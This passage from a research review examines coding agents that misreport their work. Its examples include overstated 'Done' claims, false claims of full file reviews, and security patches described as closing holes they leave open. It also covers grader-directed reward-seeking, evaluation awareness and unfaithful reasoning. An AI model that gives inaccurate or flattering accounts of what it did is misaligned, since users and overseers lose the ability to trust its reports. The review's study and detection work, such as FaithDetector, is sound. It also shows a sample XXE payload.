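|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when the directory held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component causes the silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix is "deployed and healthy", when the health check had tested the previous version |

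The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fall into two categories.

This collection can't show how often agents make unfaithful claims, because it contains no faithful ones to compare them with. The 69.3% is a share of known problems, and even that share depends on what users notice. Users can easily catch overstated success, because they try the program and it still fails. If agents overstated success and miscounted something 1,000 times each, and users caught half of the overstatements but only a tenth of the miscounts, the collection would contain 500 overstatements and 100 miscounts.

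A false report that the agent ran a test is much harder to catch. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) were wrong about which actions the agent had taken or when, and not all of those concerned tests. The true share may be higher, since users have little reason to dispute a report that a test passed.

The faulty explanations included 25 claims that presented a cause as established when the evidence didn't show it. These most closely resemble the wrong root causes in repair explanations, except that here a user objected.

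### Three reports with real work behind them

In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only when the user objected did the agent re-examine the routine and find that it discarded every statement it was supposed to run. A simplified routine with the same fault, written here for illustration, might look like this:

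```python
for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    chunk = chunk.strip()
    if chunk and not chunk.startswith("--"):
        database.execute(chunk)
```

The loop splits a file of SQL database commands at its semicolons and skips any chunk that starts with `--`, which marks a comment. But a comment above a statement ends up in the same chunk as the statement, so the loop skips both. If every statement has a comment above it, the loop creates no tables and raises no error. In the real session, every chunk began with a comment.

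A reviewer who only checked the diff for the new calls would have found them and accepted the claim. Restarting the server was a better test because it showed whether the tables existed.

The second report concerned database indexes, which let a program find rows without searching a whole table. The user wanted tables to have the same indexes whether the program had newly created, rebuilt or recovered them. The agent wrote the code, two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." In outline, the code worked like this:

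```python
def migrate(table):
    if has_composite_key(table):
        return
    rebuild_with_composite_key(table)
    ensure_indexes(table)
```

A composite key uses several columns together, for example to identify a row. If a table already had one, the function returned before the line that adds indexes, so a table with a composite key but no indexes would stay without them. The passing tests did not show what would happen to such a table, and somebody had to read the source code to find the early return. Missing indexes usually slow a program without changing its results, so a fault like this can go unnoticed for a long time.

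The third report involved Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and inconsistent formatting. An agent ran it but filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean."

"No fixes applied" means only that Biome didn't change any files. Biome can print the same line along with a list of problems, which the agent's filter would have removed. A later check did find a formatting error, but the claim would have been unfaithful even without one, because the remaining line didn't establish that the code was clean. The trajectory contains only the filtered output, so a user checking the claim would have to notice the filter or run Biome again.

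Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state what they checked, under which conditions, and what they haven't checked yet. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the successful test and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

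### The cost of a challenge

Yang and colleagues measured the work that followed in 286 of the challenged cases. On average, a case took 4.3 further user turns, about 35 tool calls by the agent, and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians are lower, at 3 turns, 19 tool calls and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases went on for much longer. The times exclude time the user spent reading, thinking or typing.

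The false claim caused only part of this effort. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, and 225 tests had passed, but it had pushed the result to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. An accurate report would have saved the user from having to discover this, but the agent would still have had to push the changes to the right place.

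Users were dissatisfied in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The false claims account for only part of this difference, because people also get annoyed when software doesn't work.

The averages also don't cover false claims that nobody challenged, which could do far more harm. If a user believes a security fix is in production when the old version is still running, the program stays vulnerable.

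### Checking a report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the trajectory before it. It works in three steps:

1. It picks out the checkable claims in the report.
2. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the kinds of error found in the challenged claims. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the version that the agent names, and whether the work covers everything that the agent calls complete.
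3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the same model received the same reports and trajectories with a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
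| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector caught more of the unfaithful claims than the plain request did and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in that part of the report.

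The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped most. The list of known errors may have given the model specific errors to look for. FaithDetector also has to judge each claim it identifies, which may have helped because a model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims may name a few and stop.

One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned `npm install`, a command that installs the packages a JavaScript project needs. The agent reported that the command had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The human annotators accepted this claim because the file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. It can evidently be too strict about claims that follow from how a tool normally works. It also missed 63 unfaithful claims, about one in eight.

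If only 5% of claims were unfaithful instead of 20.5%, the same detector would have a precision of about 67%. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The detector also needs the trajectory, so a maintainer who has only a pull request and its description couldn't use it.

### A growing share of a falling total

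Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They looked for *misalignment episodes*, in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. GPT-5.4 found 16,118 such episodes, with 93% precision in a human check of 200. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

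In one example, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and that it had verified them by running code. But when the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database had no column to store it.

The 22.58% is a share of noticed problems, not of reports, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.24%. The two studies also overlap, because Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues found.

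From February 2025 to April 2026, misalignment episodes per user turn fell, while inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports could still have become less common. Suppose 1,000 turns once led to 100 episodes, 20 of them inaccurate reports, and the same number of turns later led to 50 episodes, 12 of them inaccurate reports. The share would have risen from 20% to 24%, while the number of inaccurate reports fell from 20 to 12.

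The growing share may also be partly due to a change in the kinds of sessions. Inaccurate reporting accounts for 20.36% of episodes in code editors and 26.66% in command-line tools, and most of the command-line sessions are from later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data is therefore only weak evidence that agents' reporting improved more slowly than the rest of their work.

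### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a fixed set of files and counted the files they opened, because it is often hard to establish what an agent should have done in a real session. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model can process at once, and the prompts asked the agents to explain how much they had covered.

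The test was lenient, counting a file as read if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's results. Even so, the agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows the eight proprietary models, with percentages of all runs.

| Model | Read part of every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
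|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| **All twelve models** | **32.1%** | **13.3%** | **18.7%** | **35.9%** |

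Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code, so its row covers only 40 runs, while the others cover 100 each. The last row also includes four open-weight models.

Grok falsely claimed a full review in 8% of its runs, the lowest figure in the table. But it did not mention the gap in another 54%, so it would have misled users far more often than Opus 5.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that left files unread missed more of them. Runs with a false claim of a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that read part of every file. Runs that disclosed the unread files missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

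Asking agents to hand parts of the job to *subagents*, separate agents that work for the main one, led to more complete reviews but didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more reliable. When agents used subagents and still left files unread, they didn't disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks with many connected files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The agents were also reviewing files rather than fixing bugs, but a report on a fix can contain the same kind of claim. After the `snprintf` change, an agent might write, "Checked every caller of set_name; none depends on the old return value." If it had opened only half of the files with callers, the user couldn't tell from the diff.

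### Claims of success on failed tasks

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared each coding agent's final report with its records. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned for a better score, or 15% of the 61 reports overall. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

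The rate is lower than the 37% from SWE-chat partly because it counts only claims of completion that were contradicted. It leaves out wrong explanations, miscounts and claims that merely went beyond the evidence.

It also leaves out reports that agreed with the records but were wrong about the finished product. The coding agents could test their work on only a few sample cases. In 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on those samples, but these products averaged 9.9 on cases the coding agent hadn't seen. In such a run, the coding agent could report success without contradicting its trajectory, and a detector that relies on the trajectory would accept the report.

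*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. In simulated customer service, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did so in 616 of 1,730 failures (35.6%). In AppWorld, a set of tasks such as managing email and payments through apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures.

The 75.8% comes from models from the time of GPT-4o, so it doesn't describe current coding agents. Advani also excluded runs in which the agent stopped without stating whether it had succeeded. Both percentages are shares of failed runs. In the customer service tasks, most runs succeeded, so false claims of success occurred in only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs.

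In the customer service tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed phone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of things. Advani suggests that independent verification may discourage false claims, but one type of task isn't enough to establish this.

Advani also tested whether five language models could tell false successes from real ones. On the customer service tasks, none reached a ROC-AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even with a full description of what the task required. They tended to rate a run as successful if the agent's closing statement was confident, whatever the agent had done. A simple classifier that used word frequencies reached 0.83. FaithDetector's much better results don't contradict this, because it uses a newer model on different tasks and has to compare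 each claim with the records.

### Measurements in system cards

Anthropic has tested how models summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The blog attributes the figures to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June. AI companies publish system cards to describe how they tested a model before release.

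Fable 5's 4.6% is far below the 39% of runs in which it falsely claimed a full review in Smyth and colleagues' study. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A failing test is direct evidence of a problem, and the model only has to mention it. An unread file leaves no such evidence, so the model has to compare the files it opened with those it was supposed to open. A model may therefore have become much better at reporting visible failures without keeping better track of what it hasn't done.

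Other system card entries describe the problem but give no comparable rate. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which Smyth and colleagues quote. They also point out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

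Newer models are not always more honest. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when the operator (the company or person deploying it) told it to assert things it knew to be false. An ordinary work report is different because nobody has asked the agent to mislead the user.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The audit covered behaviour in general, not just coding reports, and cheema found little information about whether this made the model behave better or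 worse. Low rates of dishonest summaries in a company's own tests are uncertain for the same reason. Reports from real sessions largely avoid this problem, but someone has to use incomplete records to work out what the agent did.

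## Security fixes that do less than their description says

A user can usually check that a feature works by trying it. It is harder to check that a security hole is closed, because the program behaves the same for ordinary users whether the hole is open or not. The difference shows only when somebody attacks. Until then, a maintainer who believes the description of the fix may close the security report and tell users the new version is safe.

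No published study appears to have directly measured how often descriptions of security fixes are false. Researchers have instead counted fixes that keep the program working but leave the vulnerability, or its cause, in place. A description that says such a fix closes the vulnerability is false, even if the diff contains every edit it mentions.

### A claim about every possible attack

"The hole is closed" is a claim about every input an attacker might try. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define this precisely for broken access control, where a web application lets people read or change things they have no right to. Let P(q) be the decision that the application should make about a request q, and P_impl(q) the decision that its code actually makes. The vulnerable requests are

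Vuln = {q : P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow}

A patch for a reported security hole has to block every request that exploits the hole, without blocking any legitimate request that used to work. Ordinary tests mostly send legitimate requests, so they check that those still work but give little evidence that attacks are blocked. Replaying a known attack tests only one of the requests that the patch should block. If any other request that exploits the hole still gets through, a patch description such as "Users can no longer read each other's notes" is false.

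Incomplete security fixes are an old problem. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three, in the Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django. Each led to another entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and attackers could still run their own code through PyYAML after its fix. To avoid what the researchers call "a false sense of safety", they count a repair as successful only if the original attack fails against the patched program. By this test, the best of 12 models repaired 5 of 23 vulnerabilities.

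### A security setting that the library ignored

Apache Batik is a Java library for SVG, an image format written in XML. An XML file can define *entities*, short names that stand for longer text. An external entity takes its text from another file or a web address:

```xml
<!DOCTYPE svg [
  <!ENTITY secret SYSTEM "file:///etc/passwd">
]>
<svg><text>&secret;</text></svg>
```

Batik used to load external entities by default, a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2017-5662. If a website used Batik to process an uploaded image with an external entity pointing to `/etc/passwd`, the result could include the contents of that file, which lists the server's user accounts.

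In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models the faulty Java function and asked them to repair it. According to their analysis, a complete repair has to switch on a security setting in the code with `setFeature(FEATURE_SECURE_PROCESSING, true)`. It also has to change the build file, which specifies library versions, to require Batik 1.9 or later, because older versions silently ignore the setting in some cases. Most of the models switched on the setting, but none changed the version. When Garg and colleagues ran the attack, the malicious image still revealed the local file.

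A developer would not be surprised to read "External entities are now disabled" above a patch like this one. That description is hypothetical. The study tested only patches, and its prompt told the models to reply with only the patched function, so they wrote no descriptions.

The sentence correctly describes the setting added in the diff and the cause of the bug, which is the loading of external entities. It is wrong only about what the program does after the change. To notice the error, a reviewer would have to know how older versions of Batik treat the setting, or run the attack. "Switch on secure processing; not tested against the attack" would be an accurate description of the same diff because it contains no claim that the change stops the attack.

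The test was difficult because the models saw only one function and the prompt prohibited changes to anything else. Garg and colleagues then inserted that function into the program, so no reply could have upgraded Batik. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and a current coding agent could open the build file itself. The case provides little evidence about how well models repair code, but it shows how an accurate description of an edit can turn into a false claim about security.

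### Checks that stop the crash and leave the cause

Many security holes in C and C++ programs are memory errors. Researchers often find them by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program altered inputs until it crashes. The crash report shows the line where the program failed. A model can often stop the crash by adding a check at that line, but the defect may be elsewhere. Stopping the crash without fixing the defect is *crash-site suppression*, a security version of the wrong diagnoses found in ordinary bug repair.

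One example is a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby translates a script into bytecode, a compact list of instructions that its interpreter runs. For one short script, the translator replaced a 2-byte instruction with a 3-byte one after it had set the destination of a jump. The jump landed in the middle of the longer instruction, so the interpreter treated a byte of data as an instruction and eventually read past the end of a table with one entry.

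One repair tool added a check on the table position just before the read. This prevents the crash, but the translator still produces faulty bytecode. An accurate description would say that the patch prevents a read past the end of the table, without claiming that it fixes the bytecode.

That tool was Kumushi, which is meant to find root causes. Wang, Basque and colleagues built it and, in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), compared it with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ projects. Both tools used GPT-5.2. Kumushi first uses fuzzing to collect many inputs that cause the same crash, then ranks functions by how likely they are to be involved and gives the top 20 to the language model. In the mruby case, Codex did better because it wrote its own program to decode the bytecode and traced the fault back to the translator.

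Wang, Basque and colleagues checked the patches automatically by replaying the original crashing input, running the developers' tests, and fuzzing for 12 hours to find other inputs that still caused a crash. The two tools did almost equally well on these checks. Three people, drawn from a group of eight graduate students with experience in security research, then judged each patch that had passed, without knowing which tool had written it.

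| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all automated checks | 152 (85.4%) | 153 (86.0%) |
| Of these, repaired the root cause | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Of these, treated only a symptom | 23 (15.1%) | 34 (22.2%) |
| Of these, contained unrelated edits | 43 (28.3%) | 33 (21.6%) |
| Preferred, on the 144 bugs where both passed | 68 | 39 |

The raters saw no clear winner on the other 37 bugs. If they had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven as 68 to 39 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference in root-cause repairs is in the same direction but isn't statistically significant.

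Kumushi's search for root causes may not fully explain the preference. Its prompt included guidelines for good security fixes, which Codex didn't get, and it cost $4.02 per bug on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex. The raters also often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.54 on which patch was better and about 0.6 on whether a patch repaired the root cause.

In total, raters judged that 57 of the 305 patches (19%) treated only a symptom, although they had passed every automated check. A description saying that one of those patches fixed the root cause would be false, but no test result would contradict it. A claim that the patch closed the vulnerability might still be true, because 12 hours of fuzzing had found no other way to trigger the crash.

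The unrelated edits are a separate risk. Raters found them in 76 patches, or one in four. If a patch's description mentioned only the vulnerability, any significant unrelated edits would go undisclosed. Wang, Basque and colleagues didn't examine the descriptions, so how often this happened is unknown.

In one case, Codex understood a fault in the audio library libsndfile better than its patch suggests. The library decodes compressed sound in blocks. Each block starts with a header of 4 bytes per channel, and the decoder assumes that the rest divides evenly into groups the same size as the header. In stereo, a 1,024-byte block has an 8-byte header and 1,016 bytes of data, which makes 127 groups. A malformed file can specify 1,021-byte blocks, which leaves 1,013 bytes of data and an incomplete group. The decoder can then write past the end of its buffer.

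Codex first stated the right solution, checking that the data divides evenly, but dropped that check after reading more of the surrounding code. Its final patch skips any write that would go past the end of the buffer, but it rejects only blocks too small to hold the header, so the 1,021-byte block still gets into the decoder.

The study doesn't report how Codex described the patch. If Codex had based its description on its earlier reasoning, it might have written, "Reject files whose blocks don't divide evenly." That would be a phantom change, even though the diagnosis was correct.

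### Access checks that leave a way round

Access-control holes don't cause a crash, so a model can't find them from a crash report. It has to work out who should be allowed to do what, and many applications have no written record of this. Liu, He and colleagues tested eight language models and two coding agents on 46 such holes in six web applications. They wrote an attack and a test of legitimate use for each hole.

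The systems produced 2,735 patches that could be applied and built. Of these, 2,513 passed the tests of legitimate use, but 588 of those (23%) still allowed the attack. Most of the patches came from models without the full tools of a coding agent. The agents did better overall, with Claude Code fixing 79% of the vulnerabilities and Codex 77%.

Of the 588 patches, 45.9% left at least one place that needed protection without any. For example, a vulnerability might let an attacker read, change and delete the same records, while the patch blocks only reading. Most of the 588 had the wrong rule for who is allowed access, and many had several faults. A language model labeled the faults, and a panel of three people agreed with 96.3% of the labels they checked.

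The following three patches come from the study. The descriptions are illustrations, because Liu, He and colleagues tested only the code.

| Application | What the patch adds | A description that seems to fit | Why the hole stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| XWiki, for shared documents | A check of the account's `disabled` property before re-enabling it | "Disabled accounts can no longer be re-enabled." | XWiki stores this state in a property called `active` |
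| OpenEMR, for medical records | A permission check on patient reports | "Front-office staff can no longer open these reports." | The Front Office group still has the permission |
| Usememos, for notes | A method that checks who owns a note | "Only a note's owner or an administrator can change it." | The code that handles the request never calls the method |

The check added by the Usememos patch never ran, and neither did the new validation method in the Flipt patch. All three diffs contain a check that looks right, so a reviewer would have to look elsewhere in the program to see why it doesn't work.

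The models had the same difficulty in these cases, where they saw only the files that the developers' own patch had changed. When Liu, He and colleagues let the eight models open any file, the average success rate rose from 51% to 66%, and the share of patches with incomplete coverage fell from 16.6% to 5.6%.

The developers' own patches failed to stop the attack for three of the 46 holes. In another case, their patch closed the reported hole but left a closely related one open. In 2023, developers of Apache InLong, a tool that moves data between systems, found that users could delete, stop or restart other users' data sources. They added permission checks to those three operations in a commit titled "Add permission verification for StreamSource". A fourth operation, `forceDelete`, still had no check.

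The title is true of the three operations, but a reader could easily think it covers every operation. The gap lasted until June 2026. Liu, He and colleagues found it because several models had added the missing check without being asked. The gap now has its own CVE entry.

A single function can also contain a path that bypasses a fix. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatbots, displayed HTML written by the language model without removing dangerous code, so an attacker could get a script to run in another user's browser. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's patch that made HTML harmless when the program prepared messages for display. The patch stopped three versions of the attack. But if a message already had the program's display formatting, the function returned early and skipped the new protection.

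The description "Messages are now made safe before display" would be true of most messages, and replaying the attack once might have seemed to confirm it. Ma and colleagues caught the problem because they had written several versions of each attack. The developers put the protection at the last step before display, which every message must pass through.

### Why there is still no rate for descriptions

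The next table lists counts of incomplete fixes. It also includes *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), which found that 24.8% of generated security patches were fully correct, while 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. The paper concludes that this second group poses the greatest risk in practice. The table's percentages were calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Patches counted | Share that fell short |
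|---|---|---|
| Wang, Basque and colleagues | Passed all automated checks | 19% treated only a symptom |
| Liu, He and colleagues | Passed tests of legitimate use | 23% still let the attack through |
| *Why LLMs Fail* | Kept the program working | 29% were still insecure |
| Ma and colleagues | Passed tests of normal functions | 52% still let an attack through |

The last three rows show how often the sentence "This closes the hole" would be false if it accompanied every one of these patches. Real descriptions often claim less, and one such as "Add an ownership check" may be true even if the patch doesn't work. Developers who ran the attack first would also catch many of these patches before they reached a reviewer. The 52% is high partly because Ma and colleagues chose holes that involve a language model's output, which are harder to repair, and because they included the older GPT-4o.

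Studies of real pull requests don't show how often a security fix does less than its description says. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* covers 675 pull requests from the AIDev collection, of which maintainers merged 354 (52.4%). Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, found that 104 of the 675 (15.4%) had introduced at least one new problem. The study selected the pull requests by searching for security terms and then having a language model read the title and description. A pull request that described a security fix it didn't contain could therefore be included in the sample as security work, and the scan for new problems wouldn't reveal that the old one was still there.

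Models are now good at explaining insecure code, at least on small examples. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers judged 210 of GPT-5.4's explanations, covering 30 functions. One rated 205 fully correct, and the other 209. For an older and smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, the numbers were 122 and 138. The explanations described existing code rather than the effect of a fix, and the reviewers judged them against the visible code. The sentence about Batik might well have passed, because the visible code does switch on the setting.

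No published error rate seems to exist either for the explanations from Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for suggesting security fixes.

*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to study this problem, but it set out only a method in June 2026, before there were results. The researchers plan to find pull requests that mention vulnerabilities, either by catalogue number or in ordinary words such as "unauthorized access". They will then run Semgrep on the code before and after each change and record whether it introduced a vulnerability, fixed one or made no difference. The comparison covers 33,078 pull requests by coding agents, along with others by people and simpler bots from the same projects.

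This could show how often pull requests mention security without detectably changing it, but it would probably miss the cases described here. Semgrep looks for patterns in code, so its warning could disappear once the Batik patch added the setting, and the hole would then count as fixed. The missing permission checks have no standard pattern to search for. To measure the rate reliably, someone would have to extract the claims in each description and then run attacks against the patched program. Liu, He and colleagues ran such attacks for 46 holes but didn't look at any descriptions.

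## Why a fluent explanation departs from the code

Suppose a model describes the `snprintf` patch with the sentence "set_name now rejects names that are too long", when the patch cuts them short. The sentence might describe a plan the model abandoned, or repeat a phrase common in old commit messages. The model might have misunderstood what `snprintf` does, or given an account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it arrived at the fix. Or its training might have rewarded text that sounds finished. Each of these causes can produce the same false sentence, but they have different remedies, and some are supported by stronger evidence than others.

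### Text written from the plan or the session

A diff compares the first version of the code with the last, so an edit that an agent makes and then undoes leaves no trace in it. The session still contains both steps. In the `set_name` repair, this difference could produce a false description as follows:

1. The agent plans to reject names longer than 15 characters and to test the change with a 40-character name.
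2. It adds a length check that returns an error, runs the test and sees it pass.
3. It rereads the bug report, which asks for long names to be cut short, so it removes the check and switches to `snprintf`.
4. It compiles the program and writes a summary.

By now the length check appears in the plan, the edit and the test result, and only one later step removes it. A summary based on the session might read, "Added a length check and tested it with a 40-character name." The agent did both, but the final diff contains no length check, and the test ran on an earlier version of the code.

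Long sessions could make this worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the model can work through millions of tokens in a single task by *compaction*, which condenses earlier work so that the session can continue. If the condensed version mentions the length check but not its removal, the agent can correct the summary only by looking at the code again.

The evidence for this cause is correlational at best. Copilot puts its plan into the pull request before it writes the code, and phantom changes made up an unusually large share of its mismatches. But the agents differ in many other ways, and some of Copilot's pull requests may have been unfinished.

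Individual sessions also fit the pattern. In one that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had added the supporting import and not the tooltip. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent counted the tooltips it had planned or misread its own edit.

Labelling causes in more sessions hasn't settled why explanations depart from the code. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of all their misalignment episodes to lost context, but about 48% of the cause labels for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine". The labelling model's choice of cause matched the experts' judgement only 72% of the time.

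### Stock phrases from old commit messages

Developers' commit messages are often short and repetitive. A model trained on them may learn the phrases without learning which code changes they fit. In *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation*, Dong, Lou and colleagues (2023) used 90,661 commits from popular Java projects to study five neural message generators that predate large language models.

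About 90% of the generated messages followed one of four simple patterns, such as "Add missing ... to ..." or "Fix ... in ...", compared with only about half of the developers' messages. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Dong and colleagues derived the patterns from the generated messages.

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues removed the code from the diffs and left only the marks that show whether each line was added, removed or unchanged. The `snprintf` diff would become two minus signs and a plus sign. The generators still scored competitively, so they evidently made little use of what the code did. Many unrelated changes have the same marks, so a generator that relies on the marks can only guess whether the message should mention a fix or a missing check.

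Dong and colleagues increased the share of less formulaic messages in the training data, but the quality of such messages in the generators' output stayed broadly the same.

These experiments provide causal evidence about how the old generators selected words. They don't show that stock phrases made the messages false, because the scores measured similarity to the developers' wording. The stock phrase "Fix overflow in set_name", for example, is true of the `snprintf` patch. It is conjecture that the same cause applies to today's much larger models.

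### A wrong idea of what the program does

A model can describe every edit correctly and still be wrong about the effect. In another of Yang and colleagues' sessions, a search page showed only some of its results. The agent raised the service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to see everything. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

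```python
def search(text, page_size=20000):   # the default used to be 100
    ...

search(text, page_size=100)          # the call from the search page
```

A default applies only when the caller doesn't supply a value. The search page always supplied 100, so the edit had no effect there. Someone reading the diff alone would see a higher limit and probably accept the claim.

There is strong evidence that models misjudge how programs behave when they run. Cai and colleagues found that their three models correctly identified the full set of tests exposing a bug for only 23.0% to 40.9% of bugs. The models also made errors in predicting which lines would run. More accurate predictions generally went with better repairs, but this is only a correlation, and it concerns patches rather than explanations.

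The nearest thing to causal evidence is the experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues, in which models usually fixed a defect after the researchers corrected a related false claim. That experiment also measured the patch rather than the explanation. Still, a model that misunderstands the code is unlikely to describe it correctly.

### Accounts of reasoning that don't match the computation

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum, and another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model described the one taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggested that the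 model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had developed its own way of adding.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Because the researchers controlled whether the hint was present, this is causal evidence that something can influence an answer without appearing in the explanation.

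Newer results support the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 acted to please their *grader*, the program that scores their work. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the action suited the grader but the written reasoning didn't mention it. Some of those actions may have been coincidences.

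Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In an April 2026 addition to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that automated monitors inferred safety-relevant properties of a model's behaviour substantially better when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions.

None of these studies examined commit messages or bug explanations, so applying them to code is conjecture. The truth of some statements also doesn't depend on the computation that led to the edit. "Replaced strcpy with snprintf" describes the edit itself, and "ran the tests" can be checked against the trajectory. Smyth and colleagues similarly distinguish false reports of actions from explanations that leave out what drove an answer.

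A model might recognise a familiar bug and then describe a plausible investigation that it never carried out, writing, for example, "I traced the crash from the save routine back to set_name." The diagnosis could still be correct, but a reader would overestimate how much work supports it. This is hard to detect. In Levin's kernel patch, for example, neither the diff nor the message shows whether the model recalled the declaration from 2012 or worked it out.

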